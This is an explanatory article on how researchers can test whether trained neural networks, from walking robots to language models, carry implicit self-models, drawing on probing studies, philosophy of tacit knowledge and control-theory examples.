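# How to tell whether a trained network has an implicit self-model

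## What an implicit self-model is, and what it is to have none

An implicit self-model is a set of states inside a trained neural network that carry information about the network's own body, position, actions or processing, and that the network uses to produce its behaviour. Nobody built these states in or trained for them. Researchers have reported candidates in walking robots, in simulated agents that navigate houses, and in language models. The reports are hard to compare because "self" refers to a different fact in nearly every one, and "implicit" has more than one meaning. A network can also be well suited to its own body without having a self-model.

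### Networks, probes and interventions

A neural network is a long calculation. It takes in numbers (the pixels of a picture, the joint angles of a robot, a sentence in coded form), passes them through layers of simple units, and produces a label, a motor command or a guess at the next word. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable factors, called weights, and passes on a result, called an activation. Activations change with every input, whereas the weights normally stay fixed after training.

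Training sets a network's weights by running the network many times, scoring its output, and adjusting each weight in the direction that would have improved the score. In reinforcement learning, the score is a reward that an agent collects by acting, and the agent's policy is the mapping from what it observes and remembers to what it does. Only some networks can remember, either by carrying activations over from one moment to the next or by rereading some of their past inputs. A plain feedforward network has no such memory.

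To find out what the activations contain, researchers train a second, much smaller network on them, called a probe. *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents* (Wijmans, Savva and colleagues, 2023) studies agents that had to reach a given point in simulated houses. The agents could sense their own movement but had no sight or touch. A probe trained on an agent's memory could tell whether the agent's last action had ended in a collision. It was right 98% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

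A probe reads a network's activations without changing them. Testing whether the activations affect what the network does requires an intervention, which means deliberately changing them and observing the result. Ackerman and Panickssery (2024), in *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct*, found a pattern in a language model's activations that correlated with correct answers when the model was asked whether it had written a given text. At the best settings, adding the pattern made the model answer yes for every text and subtracting it made the model always answer no, regardless of who had written the text.

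### Self-models that somebody built

An explicit self-model is one that designers built as a component or trained with its own objective. The standard example is a four-legged robot that Josh Bongard, Victor Zykov and Hod Lipson described in 2006. It started without a model of how its parts fit together. It made a random movement and recorded how its body tilted, and a program then searched for fifteen simulated bodies that would have tilted the same way. Since several different bodies could fit the data, the program looked for the movement for which their predicted tilts differed most, and the robot performed that one next. After sixteen rounds, the program tested gaits on the best simulated body, and the robot walked using the gait that worked best. When the lower part of a leg came off, the program resumed its search from the old model and allowed the limb lengths to change. It found a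 body with one short leg and a new gait that suited it.

Bongard told Scientific American that the main advance was how the robot recovers, "which is to build a model of itself". Earlier robots would have needed an enormous number of trial movements, and a planetary rover that made that many might fall off a cliff.

A network can also have its own activations as the thing to model. Premakumar, Vaiana and colleagues (2024), in *Unexpected Benefits of Self-Modeling in Neural Systems*, gave networks an ordinary task, such as recognising handwritten digits, and a second task of predicting the activations in some of their own inner layers. Training minimised a combined error, or loss:

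L = w_c · L_c + (w_s / n) · (â − a)²

Here L_c is the error on the ordinary task, a is the n activations to be predicted, â is the network's prediction of them, and w_c and w_s set how much each task counts. Both â and a depend on the weights, so training can shrink the second term by improving the predictions or by making the activations easier to predict. The activations seemed to become easier to predict, since the self-predicting networks were simpler on two measures of complexity than baselines without the second task. Accuracy on the ordinary task mostly stayed about the same, although it fell sharply in the smallest digit networks when w_s was large.

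However, nothing in this design makes the network use its predictions. The network outputs them alongside the digit, and Premakumar and colleagues removed those outputs before measuring complexity. The network has the information by design, but whether that information helps produce its behaviour is an open question. *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* (Tomaszewski, 2026) does test the effect of using self-predictions. Its system disables or alters its own components, learns to predict the effect, and uses those predictions to choose structural changes. Acting on the predictions cut the average shortfall from the best available choice by 31.7% compared with ignoring them, but did not do significantly better than using a simple record of past results.

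### Two senses of "implicit"

In these cases the designers can say where the self-model is meant to be, but they can't do so for an implicit self-model. The literature on implicit self-models often confuses two ideas.

"Implicit" can mean that nobody designed the model. Jhunjhunwala, Goldfeder and Lipson (2026) use the word this way in *Evidence of an Emergent "Self" in Continual Robot Learning*, when they write that varied experience gives a learner an "implicit model of its own body". It can also mean that nobody can read the model off as a separate state. Bongard, Zykov and Lipson used this sense when they called neural networks implicit representations, and it was one reason they preferred simulated bodies, which a person can check by looking. *Neuroevolution of a Recurrent Neural Network for Spatial and Working Memory* (2021) gives a mild example. No single neuron in a robot's controller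 seemed to encode the robot's place in a maze, but all 50 recurrent neurons together gave its position to within 25 centimetres on average.

A representation can be undesigned and still easy to read. Nobody designed the blind agents' collision record, yet ten of their 3,072 memory units were enough to read it with 96% accuracy. Wijmans and colleagues use "implicit maps" to mean both that the agent has no mapping module and that the map is scattered through a general-purpose memory, though a decoder could still draw floor plans from that memory. *From Simulation to Enaction* (G. and Lindsey, 2026) uses "implicit" in a third sense, for a language model's recognition of its own text when that recognition shows in its output probabilities rather than in what it says when asked.

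From here on, "implicit" means only that nobody designed the self-model. An implicit self-model may be easy or hard to read, and the network may or may not be able to report on it.

### Tacit fit

Consider a walking policy that trained on one robot, with legs of one length. Its gait is right for that leg length, because training weeded out the gaits that were not. But leg length never varied during training, so there was never any reason for the network to keep track of it. The fit sits in the weights. If someone lengthens the legs, the activations will certainly change, since the robot stumbles and its sensors register the stumbling. What is missing is a state that takes one value for short legs and another for long ones, and that the policy uses to choose its steps. This is tacit fit: behaviour that suits the system's own properties although no internal state varies with them. (It is a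 weaker notion than the tacit knowledge that the philosophers Gareth Evans and Martin Davies analysed.)

Tacit fit can be very good. *LocoFormer* (Liu, Pathak and Agarwal, 2025) compared a general walking policy, trained on a huge range of randomly generated robots, with specialists each trained on the one robot they were tested on. The specialists averaged 0.99 out of 1 for progress towards a goal, and the generalist averaged 0.96. Walking well is therefore not evidence of a self-model. A change to the body is more revealing. *LocoFormer* reports that controllers tuned to a single body cope with small variations but "fail catastrophically" after a burnt-out motor or a broken leg.

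The distinction also bears on the emergent "self" reported by Jhunjhunwala and colleagues. They trained simulated robots to walk, wiggle and bob in rotation, and looked for groups of neurons that fired together. The largest group changed much less between behaviours than the rest of the network did, while robots that only ever walked showed no such clear separation. Damaging the stable group hurt performance more than damaging an equally large group of other neurons. But each robot kept the same body throughout, and the analysis picked out whatever stayed constant. Activity that stays constant cannot carry information about which body the robot has. Tacit fit therefore explains the result as well as an implicit self-model does, until someone changes the body and finds that the group's activity changes to match.

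### Six kinds of self-variable

A claim that a network has a self-model must specify a self-variable, the particular fact about itself that the network is supposed to track. Researchers have mostly studied six kinds.

We start with the body because it is easy to vary in robots. *LocoFormer*'s policy gets no description of the robot it controls. Over thousands of runs with four humanoid variants, its average activations in one layer started out alike, but by five seconds they had split into a separate cluster for each variant. The clusters alone are weaker evidence of a self-model than they seem, because different bodies also move differently. On a real four-legged robot with its lower legs cut off, the policy stepped in place for seven or eight seconds and then found a gait that worked. The original controller in *Reconfigurable legged metamachines that run on autonomous modular legs* (2025)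 lacks an internal variable that tracks its body. With all limbs on, it travelled about as far as a policy that had trained on many amputations and took in recent sensory history, but it fell behind with one or both hind limbs off. The history matters because a single sensor reading rarely reveals a fault. In *Learning Fault-Tolerant Locomotion with Adaptive Gait Timing* (2026), a walking policy recovered hidden fault information much better once it had one past observation, and further ones added little.

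*Learning to Navigate in Complex Environments* (2016) compares two agents in the same maze. A probe identified the position of the agent with memory correctly 87.8% of the time, and that of the feedforward agent 42.2% of the time. The probe could sometimes locate the feedforward agent because the view in front of it often reveals where it is. The feedforward agent still found the goal in 94 of 100 episodes, but it took as long on later visits as on the first, while the agent with memory cut its time from 15.3 seconds to 3.2. Having memory does not guarantee that an agent tracks its position. In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (2025), Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues gave foraging agents an extra objective of predicting their own position, which makes the result an explicit self-model. Agents without that objective could not predict where they were, and did worse in large arenas.

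The blind agent's collision record is the example for recent action. Without its memory, the same agent has only the current observation and cannot store the outcome of its last move. Its success rate falls from 95% to nearly zero, though the loss of everything else in memory must account for much of that drop.

A self-model can also represent a network's own attention. Theorists who study attention in brains call such a model an attention schema, and *Testing Components of the Attention Schema Theory in Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) counts it as one type of self-model. In *Computational characterization of the role of an attention schema*, Piefke, Doerig and colleagues (2024) trained an agent to follow a falling ball through visual noise with a movable window that cleared the noise inside it. The agent could also move a spare marker freely, and no reward depended on where the marker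 went. After training, the window's position could be predicted from the marker's position 61% of the time. Chance is 1.6%, but the fairer comparison is 40%, the figure for random marker moves, because the marker and window start together and drop at the same rate. With the marker, the agent scored 3.74 out of 4 for tracking, about the same as an agent whose marker the experimenters had made follow the window. An agent trained without any marker scored −0.39.

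Researchers disagree about whether a language model has a variable for its own knowledge, meaning an internal signal of what it can and cannot answer. Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, ignored what models say about themselves and tested whether they act on their own confidence. He found increasingly strong signs that leading models released since early 2024 do. Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, asked 20 leading models for yes-or-no confidence judgements. Once they set aside the questions on which all the models agreed, confidence no longer correlated with performance. That would fit models that can tell hard questions from easy ones but have no information about themselves in particular. *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* (2026) gives the clearest before-and-after comparison. In ten models, stated confidence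 was almost unrelated to accuracy until the researchers trained the models to make the two match, and after that training any self-model is explicit.

The sixth variable is the network's own output. Llama3-8b-Instruct, a small chat model, distinguished its own writing from human writing in 57% to 66% of cases on three of four sets of texts. The base model, which has not had the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, stayed at chance on all four. G. and Lindsey report a similar split in larger models. A chat model's next-word predictions are much less spread out when it reads its own text than when it reads another model's, while a base model shows no such difference. On a harder test in *Know Thyself?* (2025), models had to name which of ten models wrote a passage and scored close to 10%, which is about chance. It is also unclear whose output a chat model recognises.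 *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) argues that it recognises the Assistant, the character its later training mainly shapes, and cautiously uses the phrase "correlates of a self-model".

### Three criteria

Researchers can offer three kinds of evidence about whether a network has an implicit self-model. Sensitivity of behaviour means that the system's behaviour changes when only the self-variable changes. Decodable information means that a probe can recover the self-variable from the activations. Use in control means that altering the activations that carry this information changes the behaviour to match the altered value.

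A network can meet one criterion and fail another. G. and Lindsey could easily read a model's uncertainty about the next word from its activations, but pushing the activations along those same patterns barely changed the uncertainty. Changing a different internal signal, which tracks how surprising the last word was, did affect it. Failing all three criteria does not quite prove that a network has no implicit self-model, which is harder to establish than that it has one.

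Meeting these criteria does not show that a system is conscious. Bongard's robot meets all three using a simulated body and a search procedure, and nobody thinks it is aware of its missing leg. Jhunjhunwala and colleagues, who use the word "self" more freely than most, say they do not claim to have found self-reflective awareness.

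## Stating the claim so that a test could contradict it

The claim that a network has a self-model is too vague to test on its own. Before running an experiment, researchers need to write down which self-variable they think the network tracks, where in the network that information is, which behaviour uses it, and what else could produce the same behaviour. People tend to skip the last item because describing a network as having a self-model can predict its behaviour so well that looking for another explanation seems pointless.

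### The chess program and its queen

The philosopher Daniel Dennett once heard the designer of a chess program criticise a competing one by saying, "It thinks it should get its queen out early." The description was useful because an opponent could usually chase that queen around the board. But according to Dennett, the program never explicitly represented that thought. Cummins (1986), in *Inexplicit Information*, asked what could make the description apt and found that several quite different programs would fit it.

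A chess program may have no line about queens and still construct, as it runs, the goal of bringing its queen out early. It might follow a rule to bring out its highest-rated piece, which early in the game is the queen. Someone who read only the code would miss the goal. He thought this possibility was boring, but it matters to anyone who studies networks, where the equivalent mistake would be to inspect the weights and ignore the activations.

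The other programs never construct the goal. One of them considers its lowest-rated pieces first and turns to the queen only when it has found no acceptable move. Its scoring rule rewards aggression, which suits the middle of the game, but few opening moves score well, so the search reaches the queen too soon. Another program has poor tactics for controlling the centre, and good opponents exploit them until only the queen can protect its knights. If anyone has the goal of bringing the queen out, it is the opponent. Cummins compares this program to directions to his house that consist of a few turns and a parked car, which lead to the house only because of how the streets run and where the neighbours park.

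A third program contains the instruction to deploy the queen early and executes it. Cummins says the program doesn't believe the instruction, or even represent it, any more than a rubber band represents the rule "if pulled, then stretch". The program does represent the positions of the pieces, because it builds a record of them that later steps use. It has no such record of the instruction, so it can't reason from the instruction or revise it in light of evidence.

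All three programs bring the queen out early, and "it thinks it should" predicts this about equally well for each. Weaker opponents would stop the second program from doing it but not the third, and a new scoring rule would stop the first. Because the description fits all three, it can't be used to predict which change would stop a given program.

But Cummins's "inexplicit" covers more than tacit fit, and some of his cases would meet the definition of a self-model. Suppose a fault-finding program checks a circuit's capacitors only after verifying the power supply. While it checks the capacitors, its current step carries the information that the power supply works, although no stored sentence has that content. If the program were checking its own power supply, that step would qualify, because a self-model doesn't have to look like a sentence in memory.

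Lewis Smith, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, raises the same issue for trained networks in *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024). The chess system AlphaZero may prefer one move to another because a very deep search of possible continuations favoured it. Some variable must register the choice, but the reasons for it may not be stored anywhere in the system. A researcher who looks for them may find nothing, even though "it knows this move is better" still predicts its play well.

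### A language with a hundred sentences

Philosophers of language had already run into this problem with grammar. W. V. Quine pointed out that if one finite set of rules fits everything a speaker does, infinitely many equivalent sets fit it too. He asked what it could mean for one set to guide the speaker when the others merely fit. He required any answer to connect the difference somehow with how the speaker would behave in observable circumstances (quoted in Johnson and Lepore, *Knowledge and Semantic Competence*).

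Gareth Evans tried to meet that condition in 1981 with an imaginary language. *How Can the Theory of Meaning be a Philosophical Project?* (Wright, 1986) describes and criticises it. The language has ten names and ten predicates, and each sentence joins one name to one predicate, which makes a hundred sentences. If "a" names John and "F" means bald, then "Fa" means that John is bald. One theory of the language lists a meaning for each of the hundred sentences. Another has 21 rules: ten for the names, ten for the predicates, and one that makes a sentence true if and only if the thing named satisfies the predicate. The two theories give the same meaning to each sentence, so quizzing a fluent speaker on all hundred would not reveal which theory describes that speaker.

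Evans held that there is still a fact of the matter, and that it concerns causes. He used "disposition" to mean both a pattern of behaviour and the underlying state that produces it. A speaker who fits the list has a hundred such states, while a speaker who fits the rules has twenty. Two of the twenty explain the reaction to any given sentence, and each state helps to explain the reactions to ten sentences. Martin Davies, who developed the account, called a state of this kind a "causal common factor". *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (Budding, 2025) applies Davies's version to language models.

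Evans and Davies called what the second speaker has "tacit knowledge". After meeting "a" in some sentences and "G" in others, the second speaker understands "Ga" on first hearing it, while the first has to learn it separately. If illness or forgetting destroys the second speaker's grasp of "a", that speaker loses ten sentences at once. Evans thought that a full account of the speaker's brain would settle the matter. Wright replies that we would instead use patterns of learning and loss to decide which account of the brain to accept.

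*Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* (2020) retells a case from Davies in which loss is misleading. A speaker stores a hundred separate meanings in a ten-by-ten grid of memory cells that depend on two kinds of nutrient. When the supply fails, the speaker can lose all the sentences that share a name or a predicate. This looks like the loss of a word, but it is caused by the nutrient supply and not by what the cells contain. Davies therefore added revision as evidence. If the second speaker learns that "a" names Harry and not John, all ten sentences containing "a" should change their meaning together. In the grid, correcting one cell would leave the other nine as they were.

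*Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* questions whether this is a real improvement, since another contrived mechanism might imitate revision too. That is possible, but the mechanism would have to do more than the nutrients do. To copy each correction into the right nine cells, a hidden mechanism would have to sort sentences by the name they share. It would then be a common factor behind those ten sentences, which is most of what Evans claimed the second speaker has.

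### What the critics say

Wright's main complaint is that Evans's evidence supports only a claim about causes. Somebody could keep the list of a hundred meanings and add that a single brain state underlies every sentence containing "a". That would capture the causal structure without any rule about what "a" refers to. Alexander Miller replies that a theory that must deliver the right meanings is a theory of meaning, whatever form its rules take. Wright's complaint is still a useful practical warning for networks. Evidence that several behaviours share a cause is not evidence that the cause carries information about the body, so whether it carries that information needs a separate test.

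Wright also noticed that the theory has 21 rules, while Evans counted only 20 states. The rule for joining names to predicates has no state of its own, because a speaker with the right dispositions for names and predicates can already handle the combinations. Wright took this to show that Evans had not explained what the rules describe. The mismatch is less troubling in a network. A state can represent that a leg is weak, while the weights fix how that weakness should alter a jump. A claim about a self-model should cover only the state that represents the weakness.

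Evans's account is also circular. He explains grasping a name by what happens when the speaker also grasps the predicate, and he explains predicates by way of names. Wright concedes that understanding a language may really be like this, but he wants a description of a disposition to specify what it produces and when. The same difficulty arises for a pattern of activations, because its effect depends on the later layers that receive it. A claim about where in the network a self-model is must therefore identify both the state and whatever reads it.

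Heal (1994), in *Simulation vs. Theory Theory*, objects that Evans and Davies's account counts too many things as tacit theories. Suppose you carried a spare heart inside you, ran unconscious experiments on it, and used the results to predict how other people's hearts would behave. If the spare heart changed in one respect, a whole family of your predictions would change with it, so by Evans and Davies's standard the spare heart would be your tacit theory of hearts. The objection matters for robots because a weak leg is also a common cause. It changes how the robot walks, jumps and turns even if nothing inside the controller registers the weakness.

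Davies himself doubted that neural networks could qualify. He thought that inputs with a common meaning must share an identical internal property, so that the same mechanism handles them all, but networks encode even the same word a little differently in different contexts. Budding replies that similar patterns are enough if they lead to similar processing. Her test is to change the supposed common factor. If it is common, every output that depends on it should change, whereas changing one memorised input-output pair should affect only that pair.

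Her main evidence comes from Kevin Meng and colleagues, who edited the weights of GPT-J, an early large language model, so that its outputs put the Eiffel Tower in a different place. The edits mostly carried over to paraphrases and mostly didn't affect unrelated facts. But Peter Hase and colleagues found that edits elsewhere in the network worked about as well, so a successful edit is poor evidence of where the network had stored the fact.

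Whether any of this counts as "knowledge" is a separate dispute. Evans denied that tacit knowledge is belief, and compared it to a rat's avoidance of a food that once made it sick. A person who believes the food is poisonous might avoid it, keep it from the children or serve it to an enemy, while the rat only avoids it. A claim that a network has a self-model doesn't have to attribute beliefs to it. But as with the rat, a change in only one behaviour is weak evidence, because a habit usually explains it just as well.

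### The robot with a weak leg

A four-legged robot might lose strength in its left hind leg and, after some practice, walk, jump and turn well again. It may have learned three corrections, each usable by only one behaviour, or it may have one internal state that registers the weakness and feeds all three behaviours. The arithmetic resembles Evans's. To cope with a weakness in any one leg, the first design needs twelve corrections (four legs times three behaviours), and the second needs four leg states, each of which feeds all three behaviours.

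Watching the recovered robot won't settle the matter, but controlling where it gets its information helps. The experimenter freezes the weights, so that anything new has to be in the activations that the network carries forward as memory. Then the leg weakens, the robot walks until its gait has adjusted, and the experimenter has it jump for the first time since the change. The motor command before take-off is the measurement that counts, because once the robot pushes off, its sensors register how the leg performs, and even a robot with separate habits can begin to correct itself.

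| Test | Three separate habits | One shared state |
|---|---|---|
| The robot adjusts while walking, then jumps | First jump has no correction | First jump has the right correction |
| The robot adjusts while walking, the experimenter repairs the leg, then the robot jumps | First jump is normal | First jump corrects for a weakness that is no longer there |
| The robot adjusts all three behaviours, the experimenter repairs the leg, the robot readjusts while turning, then jumps | Jump keeps the old correction | Jump is back to normal |

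A correct first jump still has other explanations. The weak leg may sag while the robot is standing, so its current joint readings would be enough to produce the correct jump. To check, the experimenter can clear the memory of a robot with the same weak leg and have it jump without walking first. If that jump is also correct, the robot didn't need anything it learned from walking. Stumbling may also have made the robot more cautious in everything it does. The experimenter can test for this by weakening the right hind leg in a second run. General caution would affect the jump the same way in both runs, while a record of which leg is weak would make the jumps differ.

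The repair in the second test answers Heal's objection. Once the leg is sound again, it can no longer explain a lopsided jump, so something left over from the walk must be responsible. The third test is Davies's revision. It is much stronger than the obvious test of loss, which is to erase the memory and see whether all three corrections disappear. Three separate records could be stored in the same memory and disappear together, as the cells of the grid do when the nutrients run out.

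A failed transfer counts against one shared state, but it does not show that the robot has no self-model. Each behaviour might have its own small record of the leg. Walking might also improve turning but not jumping, in which case the claim should cover only walking and turning. Even a state that feeds all three behaviours is not necessarily a self-model. It might register soft ground on the left rather than a weak leg, which would make it a model of the world.

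### Harding's three criteria

The jumping test can show that behaviours share a cause. To find out whether the shared state represents the weak leg, a researcher needs a standard for representation, and Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, supplies one. In machine learning people often call any activation a "representation". Harding uses the stricter sense common in the philosophy of cognitive science, and proposes that a pattern of activations represents a property when three things hold:

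- **Information:** the activations bear information about the property.
- **Use:** the system uses that information to perform its task.
- **Misrepresentation:** it is possible, at least in principle, for the activations to be wrong about the property in a particular case.

The third criterion is meant to explain failures. Suppose a language model classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suggests that it misclassified "waltzes" as a verb. The suggestion makes sense only if the model has a state that registers parts of speech and can have the wrong value. A rubber band has no state that could be wrong about whether someone is pulling it. But if the repaired robot jumped as though its leg were still weak, its state for the leg would have the wrong value.

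Harding offers the criteria as building blocks for a theory of representation and does not treat them as strictly necessary and sufficient, since philosophers disagree about the details. The criteria also need adjusting for self-models. Harding writes about properties of inputs, such as whether the subject of a sentence is singular, but the strength of a leg is a property of the robot. A useful test therefore compares moments when the sensor readings are the same but the leg's strength differs.

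Each criterion has its own test. A probe tests whether the network contains the information. Removing the information tests whether the network uses it. If it does, performance should suffer. To test for misrepresentation, an intervention changes the activations to encode a wrong value, and the behaviour should then suit that value. Behavioural tests such as the first jump come before all of these, because without a change in behaviour a self-model has nothing to explain.

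### A template

A claim that a test could contradict can take this form:

> In [network], [these activations] carry information about [self-variable] under [these conditions]. [This part of the network] uses the information to produce [these behaviours]. If the activations had the wrong value, the network would make [this error]. The alternative explanations are [these], and [this result] would count against the claim.

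For the robot, it might read:

> In the robot's policy, the memory activations carry information about the strength of the left hind leg while the robot walks, jumps or turns on level ground. The layers that set the motor commands use this information to determine how hard each leg pushes in all three behaviours. If the activations took their weak-leg value while the leg was sound, the robot would push off unevenly. The rival explanations are that the robot has learned a separate habit for each behaviour, corrects its movements from current joint readings, becomes more cautious in general after stumbling, or has stored a record of soft ground. It would count against the claim if the robot had adjusted its walk but then made its first jump without a correction.

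## Testing whether behaviour depends on the network's own state

Behaviour is the easiest part of a self-model claim to test, because researchers don't have to look inside the network. They change one fact about the system, keep its environment the same, and check whether its behaviour suits the change. If they weaken a robot's leg, for example, its movements will change whatever its controller does, so they check whether the controller starts to send different commands and whether those commands suit a weak leg.

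In a simulator, researchers can change a robot's arm and keep the rest of the world exactly the same. In *Probing Invisible Actuation Shifts for Test-Time Calibration of Visuomotor Policies*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested Cosmos-Policy, a robot policy built on a video-prediction model. They tripled the stiffness of a simulated arm's low-level controller and, in a separate test, loaded the arm with a force of 30 newtons. The first camera image was the same as for the normal arm, so the policy had no input it could use to adapt its first commands to the change. Success at handling objects fell from 98% to 15% with the stiffer controller and to 9% with the load, which shows that the policy was implicitly fitted to the normal arm.

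### Damaging the body

If a robot recovers from damage, its controller has more than tacit fit. Liu, Pathak and Agarwal locked one knee of a four-legged robot controlled by LocoFormer, a general walking policy. The robot tipped forwards, shifted its weight back onto three legs, and was walking again within two or three seconds. When they locked the wheels of another robot, it switched from rolling to stepping, and when they released the wheels, it went back to rolling.

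Their results with falls are stronger evidence. A two-legged robot without ankle motors fell on its first attempt and walked steadily on its third, with the policy's memory carried over between attempts. The robot starts each attempt in much the same stance on the same floor, so its current sensor readings can't explain the improvement. In simulation, five seconds of practice raised such a robot's score from 0.87 to 0.96.

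But a robot can recover without any record of what is wrong with it. Kim (2026), in *Persistent Profile-Guided Reset-Free Recovery Improves Final Gait Selection after Irreversible Leg Damage*, contrasts two approaches. One revises a model of the body, as Bongard's robot did. The other tries a few gaits from a precomputed library on the damaged robot. A robot that recovers the second way ends up with a record of which gait works, but it may have no record of which leg is broken. A policy could learn to do something similar in training.

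Recovery from one fault is also weak evidence about another. A recurrent network can remember a fault, but *CAPABLE* (2026) points out that nothing requires it to register a lock on one joint in the same way as a lock on another. On a real arm with one joint locked, a policy with a general recurrent memory succeeded in 13 of 30 trials, while a policy that applied one learned function to every joint's history succeeded in 24. *Joint-Health-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control Under Actuator Degradation* (2026) similarly objects that adaptive policies usually infer some general context from recent history and do not estimate how much strength each joint has left. If a robot has only been shown to cope with a locked knee, we can therefore claim at most that it has a record of that fault.

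### A controller that only adds up its errors

The main rival account of recovery is very simple, and it is easiest to see with numbers. Take a small vehicle with speed x and motor command u:

x′ = −x + bu + d

Here x′ is the rate at which the speed changes, −x is drag, b is the strength of the motor, and d is any steady push from outside. The controller has a target speed r and does nothing but add up its errors:

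u′ = k(r − x)

The command rises while the vehicle is too slow and falls while it is too fast, at a rate set by k. Engineers call this integral control, and they call such a controller an integrator. The command can settle only when x = r, and the first equation then gives u = (r − d)/b.

With a fully working motor (b = 1), no wind (d = 0) and a target of 1, the command settles at 1. If the motor weakens to b = 0.8, the vehicle slows down, the errors add up, and the command rises to 1/0.8 = 1.25. If the motor works fully but there is a headwind of d = −0.25, the command rises to 1 + 0.25 = 1.25. The vehicle recovers fully in both cases, but the controller ends up in the same state, so the recovery is not evidence that the controller can distinguish a weakness in its own motor from the wind.

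This is a realistic rival explanation for trained networks, since any network with memory could learn to add up its errors. Engineers also deliberately add integrators to learned controllers. *Steady-State Error Compensation in Reference Tracking and Disturbance Rejection Problems* (Weber, Schenke and Wallscheid, 2022) found that this cut steady-state error, the error left after the system settles, by up to 52%.

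### Changing the goal

A new target separates the two causes. At r = 2, the correct command is 2/0.8 = 2.5 with the weak motor and 2 + 0.25 = 2.25 with the headwind. The two commands are equal only at a target of 1. The integrator starts from 1.25 in both cases and has to settle again, whereas a controller that tracks b and d sends the right command immediately.

Two other controllers make the test harder to interpret. One adds a stored correction to the target, and the other multiplies the target by a stored factor. After the controllers adapt at a target of 1, the stored correction is 0.25 and the stored factor is 1.25, regardless of which cause was present.

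| Controller | First command with the weak motor (2.5 is right) | First command in the headwind (2.25 is right) |
|---|---|---|
| Integrator | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Adds a stored correction | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| Multiplies by a stored factor | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Tracks b and d separately | 2.5 | 2.25 |

The multiplying controller treats every shortfall as weakness, so an experimenter who tested only the weak motor would wrongly conclude that the controller can tell weakness from wind. The experimenter has to test the controller in wind as well.

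The first command is also a better measure than recovery time. With k = 0.25, the integrator takes about 12.6 time units to bring the speed 95% of the way to the new target with the weak motor, and 9.5 in the headwind. A controller that starts with the right command takes 3. A larger k would shorten the integrator's times, so a fast integrator could be mistaken for a controller that starts with the right command.

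Data from the recovery can separate the causes. As the command rises from 1 to 1.25, the total push from motor and wind (bu + d) rises from 0.8 to 1 with the weak motor and from 0.75 to 1 in the headwind. Dividing the rise in push by the rise in command gives b, which is 0.8 for the weak motor and 1 in the headwind. The integrator goes through the same sequence of commands and speeds but keeps only the final command.

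Two recent systems make this calculation deliberately. One is PEA, a method proposed by Liu, Xie and colleagues, which makes test movements for 30 steps before each task. It pushes the arm along one axis for two steps and back for two. These pushes cancel out even if the motor is weak, so in their idealised model any net displacement must come from a steady outside force, and the size of the response to each push gives the motor's strength. They also measured what happens when a system mistakes one cause for another. A version that estimated only strength did well on the faults it was built for, but its success rate fell to zero when commands took effect a step or two late. The arm then responded to a forward push during a backward one, so the estimated strength could come out negative, which reversed the commands.

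In *RoboAda*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) describe a system that compares each command with the motion that followed, so it needs no separate test movements. It evaluates three explanations: nothing has changed, the robot scales or shifts every command, or the robot's response depends on its current state. When they reduced the arm's response to 30%, 50% or 70% of normal, the estimate reached the true value within four to six batches of commands. A load showed up as a downward shift that began when the arm picked the object up. Across five policies whose weights stayed fixed, the system raised average success under eleven physical changes from 27.8% to 62.9%. The policies would have gained much less if they had already tracked their own strength and used that information.

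Both systems have explicit body models. They show that a robot can get the information for such a model from its own movements, but they are not evidence that training produces one unprompted.

Sending the right commands doesn't require a full diagnosis either. *TAM* (Son, Shkurti and colleagues, 2026) trained a module to add whatever torque would make a real arm move like an ideal one, but not to identify why the two moved differently. With the module, the arm succeeded in 76% of 21 box-pushing trials, compared with 48% without it and 57% with a method that estimated the arm's physical parameters as it went. If friction and an added weight call for the same extra torque, the module doesn't need to tell them apart. A behavioural test can reveal only distinctions that call for different commands.

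### Erasing the memory: OpenAI's robot hand

OpenAI tested a robot hand in several of these ways, though without changing the goal. In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019) trained a recurrent network to manipulate the cube in simulations whose physics varied more and more widely. The network received no description of the physics. The real hand still managed several moves when they put a rubber glove on it or tied fingers together, but all the measured tests were in simulation.

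In each of 10,000 trials, the hand had to flip the cube 50 times, and the researchers introduced a disturbance after the tenth and thirtieth flips. Without disturbances, the time per flip settled at about four seconds, roughly 1.6 seconds less than the first flip took.

They first erased the network's memory. This leaves the hand, the cube and the grip as they were, so any change in behaviour must come from the lost memory. Flips immediately became slower, then sped up again. The slowdown was much smaller than the delay on the first flip of a trial, because a trial begins with the cube in a random position, whereas at the reset the hand already held it in a good one. Comparing only early flips with late ones would therefore have credited the memory with some of the benefit of a good grip.

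Next they kept the memory and changed the physics. Flips slowed down again, and this time the hand also failed more often than after an erasure. The researchers attribute this to the network continuing with actions that suited the old physics, which made an outdated memory worse than none. That is plausible, but hands that reached a tenth flip had probably been given easier physics than average, so newly drawn physics would tend to be harder anyway.

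The third disturbance, freezing a randomly chosen joint, is the only one confined to the body. Failures jumped and then gradually declined, though these hands never did quite as well as hands whose joint had been frozen from the start. The researchers suggest that the memory had become fixed on older information, or that the other hands had had at least ten more flips to learn from. The decline in failures is weaker evidence of learning than it seems, because hands with the most damaging breaks drop the cube early and leave the sample, so the average would improve even if no hand learned. Akkaya and colleagues avoided this problem in their timing results by counting only trials that reached 50 flips, but could not do so for failures.

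Combining the memory erasure with the frozen joint would be more informative. If erasing the memory did more harm after the hand had adapted to a frozen joint than when the hand was intact, the memory probably contained something about the joint. The researchers did not freeze any joint in the erasure trials, so the lost information could have been entirely about the cube.

Their probes support the same conclusion. The probes were used to predict, from the recurrent state, whether each of four parameters was above or below average: the cube's size, the cube's mass, the strength of gravity, and the length of the simulation's time step. None of these is a property of the hand. Accuracy started close to chance and within seconds was above 80% for size, but only 50% to 60% for mass. When there were eight possible sizes to choose from, the uncertainty fell from 3 bits to about 2 in under five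 seconds. Probes were also more accurate on networks trained in more varied simulations, rising from 68% to 83% on size in a simpler task with a plain block. Leaving aside the controls that any probe needs, this is good evidence of a model of the cube, but the evidence about the hand is only behavioural.

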